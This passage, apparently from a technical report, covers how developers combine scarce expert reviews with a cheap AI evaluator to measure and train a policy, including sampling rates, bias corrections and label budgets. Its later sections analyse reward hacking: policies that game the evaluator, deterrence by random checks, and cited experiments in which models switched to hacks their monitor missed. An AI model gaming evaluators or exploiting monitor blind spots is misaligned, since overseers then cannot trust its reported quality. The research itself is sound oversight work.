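When all labels were trusted, the policy won 81.6% of comparisons judged by Haiku and 77.2% of those judged by GPT-6 Luna. With 10% trusted labels, DB-DPO therefore closed about 40% of the gap between pooling and fully trusted labels, as judged by Haiku. It did about as well with 10% trusted labels as pooling did with 30%. At 5%, its advantage over pooling was smaller, and with GPT-6 Luna as the judge it was well within the margin of error (about ±1 point).

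Those margins cover only the choice of test prompts. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so another training run could give a somewhat different result. The pattern was similar on two other tasks, where DB-DPO's win rate rose from 83.1% to 86.8% for positive film reviews and from 57.0% to 59.7% for dialogue. The researchers built a simple bias into the judge for each task, and an evaluator's natural mistakes may be harder to correct. They also didn't test a sampling rate close to the company's 1%, but 5% of their pool was about 740 labels, fewer than the company's specialists produce in a month.

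The theory behind DB-DPO suggests that the number of human labels matters more than their share of all labels. The error from having few human labels depends on ν/n, where ν is the rate at which the AI and the humans disagree and n is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement rate therefore reduces this error as much as doubling the number of human labels.

### When the labelled answers come from elsewhere

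In these experiments, the trusted labels covered pairs from existing collections, while the AI judge labelled pairs that the starting policy wrote. The judge's average error may differ between the two sets, so subtracting the error measured on the first set could leave some bias in the second or add more.

The same problem can arise in code review. Suppose the evaluator overrates short changes by half a point and long ones by three points, and 80% of changes are short. The average error is one point. If specialists skip half of the long changes in a random sample of 1,000, they return verdicts on 800 short changes and 100 long ones. The average error among these is 0.78 points. Counting each long change twice brings the average back to one point.

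DB-DPO uses weights of this kind, called density weights. For each of the two answers in a labelled pair, the developer divides the probability that the AI-labelled source would produce it by the probability that the human-labelled source would. The weight is the product of the two ratios. If both answers are twice as likely under the AI-labelled source as under the human-labelled one, the pair gets a weight of four. The probabilities are often unknown, so Xia and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two sources apart and estimated the weights from its output.

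For summaries, the estimated weights raised DB-DPO's win rate, as measured by Haiku, from 74.0% to 74.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Larger mismatches can matter more. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) simulated cases where the people and answers in the labelled sample differed from those of interest. Standard prediction-powered methods then gave confidence intervals that missed the true value far too often. Their alternative combines weights with a model that predicts human ratings, and it works if either the weights or the model is good enough. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar principle to training on preferences.

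The weights are unnecessary if the developer draws the checked pairs at random from the policy's own output. The checked and unchecked answers then come from the same source, so every ratio is 1 and DB-DPO has no error from badly estimated weights. This is an advantage of spot-checking over buying or reusing a labelled dataset, provided that specialists judge every pair the developer draws.

The advantage lasts only until the policy changes. Xia and colleagues also tested DIPO, a second method in which the policy writes new answers throughout training while the human labels stay the same. DIPO reweights the old labels at each step, and the researchers kept part of each weight between 0.8 and 1.25 to stop a few pairs from dominating. Its results were less consistent: with 30% trusted labels, it barely beat its pooled counterpart with Haiku as the judge, 68.2% to 67.9%, and clearly lost with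 GPT-6 Luna, 63.5% to 68.8%. Adding a term based only on the trusted labels made it beat pooling at every share of trusted labels with both judges, but also let the policy move further from its starting point.

Correcting a new version's score with error rates measured on an old version can make the score much less accurate. Suppose 60% of the code changes from each version are good. An AI judge passes 90% of the old version's good changes and 40% of its bad ones. It passes the new version's good changes at the same rate, but the bad ones look more convincing and it passes 50% of them. The judge's overall pass rate rises from 70% to 74%, a false improvement of four points. Correcting the new figure with the old error rates gives (74 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 68%, which is eight points above the true 60%.

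Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found this effect in 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 real software problems. Reusing the judges' error rates from the old version raised the error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The judges also tended to accept more of the failed fixes when a more capable agent wrote them. So each time the company retrains its policy, it needs a new correction based on verdicts on the new policy's answers.

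### How many labels a judge can save

A correction removes the evaluator's bias, but it doesn't make verdicts much less necessary if the evaluator is weak. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no better than the model it judges can save at most half the labels. The cheap scores can make each verdict worth at most two, even if there are millions of them. Their main result depends on these conditions:

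- The verdicts and the judge's scores are both binary, such as pass or fail.
- The purpose is to estimate the model's average score, and the estimate has to be unbiased.
- The labelled answers are a uniform random sample.
- The judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers pass.

Suppose specialists would pass 80% of the company's changes and the evaluator agrees with them 80% of the time. An evaluator that passes everything would agree just as often and provide no information. A more realistic evaluator might pass 87.5% of the good changes and half of the bad ones. Its squared correlation with the specialists' verdicts is only 0.14, so 1,000 verdicts combined with its ratings are as informative as about 1,160 verdicts alone. An evaluator that caught every bad change but wrongly failed a quarter of the good ones would raise that to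 1,600. In each case the evaluator is wrong about 20% of the changes, as often as the policy fails, so its mistakes make it harder to count the policy's failures.

A better judge raises the ceiling. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is below 1, each verdict can be worth at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could therefore make a verdict worth up to four. Dorner and colleagues proved this more general limit for the standard correction method, including when the judge gives graded scores instead of a pass or fail.

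In tests on a multiple-choice knowledge exam and a set of chatbot comparisons, the savings with pass-or-fail judges were usually well below the limit of a factor of two. They exceeded it only when leading models judged a much weaker one. With graded scores, a judge also slightly exceeded the limit on a model about five percentage points less accurate than itself.

Dorner and colleagues describe several ways around the limit. Judging may be much easier than doing the task, or there may be enough data to train a specialised evaluator. A developer can also divide the answers into groups and sample each one separately, but this rarely brought savings above a factor of two in their tests. Spot-checking trains a specialised evaluator, so it may escape the limit if the verdicts are plentiful and easy to predict. An evaluator that starts as a copy of the policy, as in Ye and Benton's experiments,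 has no such advantage at first.

Ye and Benton's savings of 10 to 20 times are consistent with this limit, which applies to measuring how good a policy is. Their study measured how much expert grading a policy needs to improve, and an evaluator can help with that by ranking answers well, even if its scores are biased. A company could therefore train mostly on the cheap evaluator's scores and still need nearly as many expert verdicts as before to learn whether the training had worked.

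Comparing two versions of a policy can be harder still. Li extended the analysis to this case and showed that the saving depends on how similar the versions are. Successive versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves few differences for a judge to detect. The judge helps more if its mistakes also repeat from one version to the next, because they cancel in the comparison. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's scores narrowed the uncertainty interval by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would have.

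## How many answers to check under a fixed budget

The company uses its specialists' verdicts to measure how good the AI's code is and to train the cheap evaluator. These two uses can need different sampling rates. For measurement, a formula gives the best rate from the two prices and the evaluator's typical error. For training, the right number of verdicts depends on how fast the evaluator learns from them, which developers must find by experiment.

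### The best uniform rate for measurement

Angelopoulos and colleagues, whose estimator uses the correction term, worked out which rate gives the most accurate estimate of the average verdict for a fixed sum of money. If every answer has the same chance of a check, the best rate is

p = √[(c_g / c_h) × M / (Var(H) − M)]

- c_g is the price of one cheap score, and c_h is the price of one costly check.
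- M is the average squared gap between the verdict H and the cheap score G.
- Var(H) is the variance of the verdicts, which measures how much they differ from one answer to the next.

The formula follows from the estimator's error. Every answer gets a cheap score and a share p also gets a check, so a budget B covers T = B/(c_h × p + c_g) answers. Substituting this T into the formula for the expected squared error, and dropping whatever doesn't depend on p, leaves

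c_h × p × (Var(H) − M) + c_g × M / p.

As p increases, the first part grows because money spent on checks can't be used to score more answers, and the second part shrinks because more checks measure the evaluator's bias better. The sum is smallest when the two parts are equal, so setting them equal and solving for p gives the best rate.

This holds only if M is less than Var(H) × c_h/(c_h + c_g). Above that limit, the best rate is 100%, so the developer should check every answer it uses and buy no cheap scores.

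In the code example, a review costs $100 and a cheap score costs $1. Suppose verdicts are pass or fail and specialists would pass half the changes. Then Var(H) is 0.25. If the evaluator also gives a pass or fail, M is the share of changes on which it disagrees with the specialists.

With 5% disagreement, the best review rate is √(0.01 × 0.05/0.20), or 5%. Each change then costs $6 on average, and the expected squared error is 29% of what it would be if the company spent the same money only on reviews. On a budget of $200,000, the company would score about 33,300 changes and review 1,670 of them. Its estimate of the pass rate would typically be off by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points if it spent the whole budget on 2,000 reviews.

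With 20% disagreement, the best rate is √(0.01 × 0.20/0.05), or 20%. The squared error is then 88% of what reviews alone would give, so the evaluator hardly helps.

The next table gives the squared error at other rates, again as a percentage of the error from spending the whole budget on reviews.

| Sampling rate | Evaluator wrong on 5% of changes | Evaluator wrong on 20% of changes |
|---|---|---|
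| 1% | 42% | 160% |
| 2% | 32% | 121% |
| 5% | 29% | 97% |
| 10% | 31% | 90% |
| 20% | 38% | 88% |
| 50% | 61% | 92% |

Small changes around the best rate matter little. With the better evaluator, any rate from 2% to 10% works almost equally well. But a rate that is too low for a poor evaluator makes the estimate worse than having no evaluator. A higher rate is therefore safer when a developer is unsure how good the evaluator is. In this example, 10% is close to the best choice in both columns.

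The formula also assumes that the supply of answers is unlimited and that the developer pays for each score only to make the estimate. These assumptions fit a team testing a new model before release, but not the company's monthly routine, in which the evaluator has to score all 100,000 changes anyway to provide rewards for training. Using those scores for the estimate adds no cost, so the best plan is to buy as many reviews as the company can afford and spread them over the month's changes. With 1,000 reviews and the better evaluator, the typical error is 0.7 points.

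The best rate depends on the square root of the price ratio, so a check that becomes four times as expensive should be half as frequent. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives example prices of $5 for a human judgement and a cent or less for one by a language model. At a ratio of 500 to 1, the best rate for the better evaluator is 2.2%. Even if the model's scores were free, the squared error could not fall below M/Var(H) of the error from reviews alone. That fraction is 20% for the better evaluator and 80% for the poorer one.

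### Calibrating a weak evaluator first

A developer can often lower M without buying a better evaluator. If the evaluator is wrong on 20% of changes, equally often in both directions, a "pass" means there is an 80% chance that a specialist would pass the change. Recording 0.8 for a pass and 0.2 for a fail, instead of 1 and 0, lowers M from 0.20 to 0.16. The best rate then drops from 20% to 13%, and the squared error drops from 88% to 74% of what reviews alone would give. Angelopoulos and colleagues similarly calibrated their cheap scores before using them.

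Calibration is essential when the evaluator is no more accurate than the policy. Dorner and colleagues proved that in this case cheap scores can save at most half the labels. If specialists would pass 80% of the changes, Var(H) is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. An evaluator that is wrong on 20% of them has an M of 0.20, which exceeds Var(H), so under the formula it is better to ignore its raw scores. The evaluator in the earlier example, which passed 87.5% of good changes and half of the bad ones, has this error rate. After calibration, its best sampling rate is about 25%, and using it reduces the squared error by only 7%.

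### Working back from the precision needed

A developer may have a target precision instead of a fixed budget. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated how many human reviews a study needs to reach a target precision if an AI judge also scores every item. Let n* be the number of reviews needed without the judge, and R² the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions made from the judge's scores. As the judge scores more items, the number of reviews needed falls towards n* × (1 − R²), but never below it.

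For example, if n* is 200 and R² is 0.7, the minimum is 60 reviews. With 2,000 cheap scores the study needs 65, and with 400 it needs about 92. The gain from more cheap scores depends heavily on how good the judge is. When n* is 100, doubling the number of scores from 200 to 400 cuts the reviews needed from 33 to 25 if R² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if R² is 0.1. R² has to be estimated in a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the main study will have too few reviews.

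According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a budget is best split when the share spent on costly labels equals the share of the estimate's variance that comes from having so few of them. The 5% rate above meets this condition, since reviews take five sixths of the budget and account for five sixths of the squared error. At the company's 1% rate, reviews take half the budget but account for 96% of the error. If the company were paying for the scores only to measure quality, it should move money from scores to reviews. *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports a similar imbalance in its own data, where about 90% of the uncertainty came from the calibration step when there were 50 costly labels for 1,000 prompts.

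### Checking doubtful answers more often

A uniform rate gives as many reviews to changes that the evaluator judges reliably as to those it often gets wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues also derived an active rule, which varies the rate from answer to answer. Let u(x) be the expected squared gap between verdict and score for an answer x. The rule sets the chance of a check as follows:

- if √u(x) is at or below a threshold τ, the chance is γ × √u(x);
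- if √u(x) is above τ, the chance is 100%.

The factor γ sets the overall amount of checking and depends on the prices and variances. Below the threshold τ, the checking rate grows with the square root of the expected squared error, so an answer with four times the expected squared error is checked twice as often. Above τ, the cheap score is so unreliable that it is better to always buy the verdict. A computer search finds the best τ.

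Suppose 80% of the company's changes are routine, and the evaluator is wrong on 1% of them. The other 20% are complex, and it is wrong on 21% of those, so the overall disagreement is still 5%. The active rule checks 2.2% of the routine changes and 10.2% of the complex ones, and the evaluator is not wrong often enough on either group to reach the threshold. The squared error falls to 19% of what reviews alone would give, compared with 29% at the best uniform rate. Each correction term has to use its own group's checking rate, so the developer multiplies the gap by about 45 for a routine change and about 10 for a complex one.

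Varying the rate helps less when the groups are more alike. In Kim's calculations with two groups, it saved up to 12.9% of the reviews when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both rules on real data. In one test, they estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena. A small language model gave the cheap scores, and the majority of ten judgements by a larger model served as the costly check. For a typical error of five percentage points, the active rule needed about 40% of the budget required when using costly checks alone. It needed about 50% on a subset with only the easiest and hardest comparisons for the small model.

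Much of this saving came simply from using the cheap scores. On the full set of comparisons, the active rule did only slightly better than the best uniform rate, and on an image recognition task the two were about equal. On a collection of summaries rated by humans, the cheap scores were so weak that both rules gained little. Yet a version of the active rule that was given the evaluator's true error on each answer did far better on several tasks. The difficulty of predicting where the evaluator will be wrong therefore limits active checking in practice.

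### The cold-start problem

Both rules depend on numbers that nobody knows before seeing some verdicts. In the Chatbot Arena test above, Angelopoulos and colleagues took these numbers from comparisons between other models. In other tests, they collected verdicts on the first 200 answers and used those to set the rates, which gave smaller gains. Two hundred verdicts is a lot for a small study, since using verdicts alone, it takes at most 100 to get an error of five points on a pass-or-fail question.

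200 verdicts are enough to set the uniform rate. If the true disagreement is 5%, an estimate from that many verdicts will usually fall between 2% and 8%, which gives a uniform rate between about 3% and 7%. The table shows that any rate in that range is nearly as good as the best one.

The active rule is more sensitive to bad error estimates, because it needs one for each kind of answer. Suppose the evaluator is overconfident, so the company believes the evaluator is wrong on one routine change in 10,000 when it is really wrong on one in 100. The rule would then check only 0.2% of the routine changes. When a check found a mistake, the correction term would multiply it by more than 450, making the estimate very erratic. The squared error would be 54% of that from reviews alone, and nearly twice that from a uniform rate.

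This happens with real data too. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) estimated how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's political messaging, using a survey taken after the 2020 election and a model that predicted people's answers. When the model had little training data, asking the people it was least sure about gave a less precise estimate than asking people at random. Active sampling was also often unreliable in three tasks that used GPT-4o's stated confidence to decide which texts humans should label.

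They address this by mixing the two methods. If the active rule gives an answer a checking rate of 0.1% and the uniform rate is 5%, an even mix on their preferred scale gives about 0.7%, before a final adjustment to keep the total within budget. The mix starts close to uniform and shifts towards the active rule as more verdicts show where the model makes mistakes. In their experiments, the mix almost never did worse than either method alone. A company with few verdicts could get much of the same protection by setting a minimum checking rate for every kind of change.

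### Why every answer needs some chance of a check

Skipping the answers on which the evaluator is most confident can bias the estimated pass rate. Suppose these answers make up 80% of the code changes, the evaluator passes all of them, and specialists would fail 5% of them. If the company never reviews them, its estimate of the overall pass rate will be four points too high, however many of the other 20% it reviews.

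A minimum sampling rate is also needed to limit the squared error, which contains the average of u(x) divided by the answer's sampling rate. That term grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. A very low minimum also weakens the M/p bound on the total number of mistakes, because when rates vary, the proof has to divide by the lowest one. A minimum of 0.1% therefore raises the earlier limit of 5,000 mistakes to 50,000.

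### How many good labels training needs

For training, the developer also has to choose between a few accurate labels and many cheap, unreliable ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using language models that are now old. They trained Llama-3 8B to answer yes-or-no questions, first on weak labels from a much smaller model and then on correct ones. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one.

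The results, averaged over five tasks, showed three regimes. Buying only weak labels was best with a budget of up to $64 (the quantity-dominant regime), a mixture was best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only correct labels was best from $1,024 (the quality-dominant regime). The following results are averages over three tasks.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
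| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257 and nine weak labels for every correct one, about half the money went to each type of label. At $1,025, the weak labels took only about 4% of the money, so the change from one regime to another is gradual.

Weak labels are useful at first because most of them are right, and a model can learn the task from a large number of them. Once it has learned what it can from them, buying more adds little, and the money is better spent on correct labels. On these tasks, that point came at about 1,000 correct labels, which is the company's monthly supply of reviews. A code evaluator may need more, because judging code is harder than answering short reading questions.

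Larger models seemed to need fewer good labels. On a broad test of knowledge, 1,024 correct examples did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what the 70B version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten examples. This fits Shlegeris's conjecture that developers should buy fewer, more expensive labels as models improve. Mallen and Belrose call the evidence weak, partly because OpenAI's training service differed from their setup in ways that could have helped GPT-4o-mini. They didn't test reinforcement learning or tasks that require accuracy above 99%.

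They also tried buying correct labels for the questions where the half-trained model's predictions were least certain. With a $257 budget, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. It made no difference at other budgets.

Getting every label right costs more. In *ACT as Human* (2025), an AI model labels a dataset, a critic flags the labels that look wrong, and people correct them. The ideal number of human corrections equals the number of mistakes the AI makes. Because the critic misses some mistakes, the paper recommends paying for somewhat more corrections than that. An extra 10% nearly closed the remaining gap in training performance on four of six datasets. An evaluator that was wrong on 5% of the company's changes would need at least 5,000 reviews a month under this plan, five times what the company can afford. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*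 (2025) accepts some wrong labels and buys expert labels, mainly where the AI is unsure, until it can guarantee that the share of errors is below a chosen limit.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

More recent work suggests that, in reinforcement learning, the timing of labels can matter more than their number. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a language model with nine billion parameters on preferences between pairs of its answers. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for the human judges. They compared four ways of spending the same number of labels:

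- Offline training collected all the labels on the original policy's answers, then trained the evaluator and the policy once.
- Periodic training collected new labels and retrained both models after every 25,600 choices.
- Online training updated both models after every 64 choices.
- Information-directed training also updated after every 64 choices, but asked about the two answers, out of 16, on which a hundred small versions of the evaluator disagreed most.

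The information-directed method did as well with fewer than 20,000 choices as offline training did with 200,000. Online and periodic training also beat offline training. Asghari and colleagues project that the information-directed method's advantage over offline training would grow to a factor of 1,000 at a million choices, but this projection extends fitted curves far beyond the data.

Earlier online methods tended to collapse after a certain amount of training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reward signal. Their savings therefore depended on a stable training method as well as on fresh labels.

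The benefit of asking about uncertain pairs seems at odds with Ye and Benton's finding that selecting uncertain answers was no better than selecting at random. One possible reason for the difference is that many random pairs are nearly identical. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the model had to classify a comment as positive or negative, and the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The evaluator learns nothing from a judge's choice between those. A specialist who reviews one code change at a time can't waste a verdict this way. The evaluators in the new study also learned from thousands of labels, whereas Ye and Benton chose a few examples from about 100.

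Other researchers are studying how to use a limited number of labels in reinforcement learning. *DE-Venus* (2026) selects the most useful problems to label, constructs weaker rewards for the unlabelled ones and corrects doubtful labels during training. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) chooses a fixed number of situations in which to reveal the reward, then trains a reward model on them. Neither method replaces a random sample for measuring quality, because the developer selects the labelled cases for their value in training.

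### Changing the rate over time

These results favour a high sampling rate at the start, when the developer knows little about the evaluator's errors, and a lower one once the evaluator's predictions have proved accurate. The sampling rate should rise again after the policy changes, because error rates measured on the old version may no longer apply. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how long a trained judge remains useful.

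Suppose the company retrains its policy every week and can review 250 of that week's 25,000 changes. It could review 10% of the first 1,000 changes and spread the other 150 reviews over the remaining 24,000, a rate of about 0.6%. If the new policy makes a new kind of mistake in 3% of its changes, the first 100 reviews have a 95% chance of including at least one example. At a constant 1% rate, the company would review only about ten of the first 1,000 changes, and the chance would be 26%.

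The earlier warning makes the weekly estimate less precise. With an evaluator that is wrong on 5% of changes, the typical error in the pass rate rises from 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The estimate stays unbiased if the company divides each correction by the rate that applied when it drew that change. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow the rate to depend on any earlier results, so the company can set each day's rate using the verdicts it already has.

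A hundred reviews are enough to tell a good evaluator from a poor one, since 5% disagreement would produce about five conflicts and 20% about twenty. They can't reliably distinguish 5% from 8%, so the company shouldn't cut the review rate because of one good week. The rate also has to be high enough to deter gaming, which may require more reviews than an accurate estimate does. If conflicts become more common in later reviews, the company can do some of the next week's reviews early or pause retraining until specialists have looked at more of the new code.

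## When gaming the cheap evaluator pays

A gamed answer gets extra reward unless someone checks it, in which case it loses reward. At a low enough sampling rate, the gains outweigh the losses, so training reinforces gaming, whether or not the fast policy has anything like an intention to cheat.

### The deterrence condition

Let g be the extra reward that a gamed answer earns over an honest one when it goes unchecked. Let L be how much less than the honest answer it earns when the costly check catches it. Gaming pays when

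(1 − p) × g > p × L

and it breaks even at p = g/(g + L). If g is 0.1 and L is 1, p must reach about 9%. For the company in the example, that means about 9,100 reviews a month at a cost of $910,000, and it can afford 1,000. Its 1% rate deters only gaming that gains about a hundredth of the penalty or less.

The spot check may also miss some gamed answers. If it catches a share d of them and the missed ones keep their extra reward, p × d replaces p in the condition. With d at 60%, p must reach about 15%. The next table shows how the minimum rate depends on the gain when L is 1.

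| Gain from gaming, g | Check catches every gamed answer | Check catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 56% |
| 2 | 67% | no rate is enough |

Gains as large as the one in the last row are realistic if the specialists' verdict replaces the evaluator's score. Suppose an honest code change gets 7 out of 10 from both the evaluator and the specialists, while a gamed one gets 9 from the evaluator and 4 from the specialists. Then g is 2, L is 3, and the company would have to review 40% of its changes to deter gaming. With fewer reviews, it would need an additional penalty for gamed changes that specialists catch.

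The condition treats g as fixed, but spot-checking also retrains the evaluator, which can reduce g. If 5% of the month's 100,000 changes are gamed, a 1% sample will include about 50 of them. An evaluator that learns from those 50 to recognise the gaming will give lower scores to all 5,000, and gaming may then no longer be worthwhile even at a 1% sampling rate. The condition therefore matters most for gaming that the evaluator has not yet learned, or cannot learn, to recognise.

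### Crime, inspections and peer grading

Economists have long used this reasoning to study law enforcement. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974; first published 1968) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. His offenders keep the proceeds even if convicted, but then pay a fine f, so f corresponds to g + L. An offender who cares only about the average outcome benefits from the offence when g is greater than p × f.

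Such an offender cares only about the product of p, the chance of being caught, and f, the fine. Catching people is expensive and collecting fines costs society very little, so the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and impose enormous fines on them. To offset a gain of 0.1, the fine must be 1 at p = 10%, 10 at p = 1% and 100 at p = 0.1%.

Becker also noted that judges commonly believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In his model this is true only of offenders who like taking risks, and for them a very low p is no longer the best policy.

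In Becker's model, offenders take the chance of conviction as given. Inspection games, which researchers have applied to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion, treat the inspector as a player too. If nobody ever broke the rules, an inspector who wanted to save money would stop inspecting, and breaking the rules would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, both sides therefore act at random.

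von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends a classic version in which an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. The other party can count the visits. Suppose there is one visit in ten days, the other party plans a single violation, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from getting away with it. The inspector should then visit on the first day with probability 1/11, on the second with probability 1/10 if the visit is still unused, and so on. Once the visit is over, a violation is safe. Even against this best schedule, the violator can expect 9/11 of the full gain.

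A monthly review quota would have the same weakness if the fast policy could detect how many reviews were left. A separate random draw for each answer avoids this, because earlier checks then don't help predict later ones. The inspector also does better by committing to a random schedule in advance. In von Stengel's model, the other party then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. A developer can make a similar commitment by building the draw into the training software and reserving the reviewers' time.

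Teachers face a related problem when students grade one another's essays. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyses a scheme in which a teaching assistant also grades an essay with probability p. If the assistant grades it, the student grader's reward depends on how well the two grades agree. Otherwise, the reward is fixed. Let c be the effort of grading carefully, measured in the same units as the reward, and D the extra reward that careful grading earns over the best lazy strategy when there is a check. Careful grading is worthwhile once p reaches c/D, which is 10% if D is ten times c.

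The three researchers also considered schemes that reward the unchecked students for agreeing with one another. They proved that every such scheme they knew of that met their conditions needs at least as many checks as spot-checking alone to make honest grading the most attractive outcome. Students can agree without reading the essays, for instance by grading them on length, so the checks have to outweigh the rewards for that as well. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) rates such schemes by the share of tasks that a spot-checking scheme would have to verify to do as well.

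A cheap evaluator can also reward superficial features. Giving every unchecked answer the same reward would remove the gain from exploiting those features, but 99% of the answers would then provide no training signal.

### What the correction term changes

The correction term is the difference between the verdict and the cheap score (verdict minus score), divided by p. The penalty therefore grows as checks become rarer, which is the trade Becker described. If a developer adds this term to the rewards used in training, the expected reward for an answer equals its expected verdict for any p above zero.

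Suppose an honest answer gets zero from both the evaluator and the costly check, while a gamed answer gets 0.1 from the evaluator and −1 from the check. If 1% of answers are checked (p = 1%), an unchecked gamed answer earns 0.1. A checked one also receives a correction of −1.1/0.01, or −110, so it earns −109.9. The average is 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 109.9, which is −1. At p = 0.1%, a checked gamed answer earns about −1,100, but the average is still −1, so gaming no longer earns more than honesty on average.

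The drawback is that the reward is noisy. The standard deviation of the reward for a gamed answer is 1.1 × √((1 − p)/p). At p = 1%, this is about 11, or 11 times the average penalty, and training would need about 480 gamed answers to reduce the standard error of their average reward to 0.5. At p = 10%, the standard deviation is 3.3 and training would need about 44.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, measured the harm this noise does. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles, using a cheap test that accepted some wrong answers. A stronger check examined a random 28% of the accepted answers. Each accepted answer earned 1.2 points, and the researchers wanted gamed answers to average −0.8, so the correction lowered the score of each one they caught to −5.94.

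Gaming fell from about a quarter of the answers to below 1% in every run. However, the model's accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of a model trained with a fixed penalty and a more selective choice of answers to check. When the stronger check examined every accepted answer, accuracy came within about two points of the selective method's. The aim of the correction was therefore sound, and the loss came from the randomness of the sampling.

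The correction also depends on how the training algorithm processes rewards. Many algorithms divide each answer's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. In a group of eight, this keeps the advantage from falling below about −2.5, however large the penalty. The other seven answers, including gamed ones that nobody checked, then look good by comparison. With this division switched on, 19% of the answers in the researchers' single run were still gamed at the end of training.

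The size of the penalty matters too. In another single run, the correction was meant to give gamed answers the same average reward as honest failures, and about 15% of answers were still gamed. An accurate verdict may remove the reward for gaming without making it worse than failing honestly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested a different correction on a small language model and got more correct answers and less gaming, even when it checked only a quarter of the accepted answers.

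No correction can make up for a check that is systematically wrong. If the check in the example misses 40% of gamed answers at random and gives those the evaluator's score of 0.1, the average verdict is −0.56 and the AI still does worse by gaming. If the check always misses one kind of gaming, it gives all those answers 0.1, so the correction is zero and the AI does better by gaming even if the developer checks every answer.

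Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, showed this with an 8-billion-parameter language model. They penalised every answer that an automatic monitor flagged, but the monitor detected only one kind of gaming. The model stopped that kind and learned another, which it used in about 26% of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor could have concluded that the gaming had stopped.

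### Whether a trained network behaves like a rational offender

Unlike Becker's offender, who can weigh the fine before committing the offence, a network in training changes only in response to rewards it has already received. At p = 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 gamed answers in a row will all escape checking, and each unchecked answer strengthens the habit of gaming. When a check catches a gamed answer, the penalty of 110 can also weaken harmless habits that appeared in the same answer.

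The deterrence condition can still predict how training will change a model's behavior. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to solve programming problems. Passing the cheap test earned 3.5 points, an honest failure earned 0.5, and a gamed answer that was caught earned −2.5. At a sampling rate of p, a gamed answer therefore earns 3.5 − 6p on average, which is more than an honest failure earns unless p is at least 50%. The researchers checked a random third of the passing answers, so gaming still earned about 1.5 on average. As the condition predicts, gaming increased, from 24% of answers to between 46% and 56%. Without any checks, it reached 53%.

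The condition is less useful when the sampling rate varies. With the same penalty and budget rule, the researchers also tried checking every passing answer in some groups and none in others, starting with the groups where the fewest answers passed. Gaming almost disappeared within about ten training steps, and this method used about half as many checks. It concentrated the checks on groups where few answers passed, which is where a gamed answer gains the largest advantage.

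This method failed in both runs that checked only a tenth of the passing answers, and it doesn't produce a random sample for measuring quality. It was also tested with a stronger check that was reliable and took few resources to run, unlike the debates and specialist reviews that spot-checking is meant to ration.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested Becker's claim that only the product of p and f matters. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters against a cheap evaluator and used a pair of larger reward models as the expensive oversight. A checked answer received the larger models' score, minus a fine if the cheap evaluator had overrated it by more than a set amount. They varied the sampling rate across versions of the experiment and set the fine so that the product of the two was always 1.

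If the model had behaved like Becker's offender, every version should have worked equally well. Instead, frequent mild checks did better. Other language models judged how often the trained model's answers beat those it had given before training:

| Sampling rate | Fine per point of overrating | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

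Without checks, 41% of the rise in the cheap evaluator's scores had no matching rise in the larger models' scores. Checking 2% of answers reduced this to 20% but hardly improved the answers.

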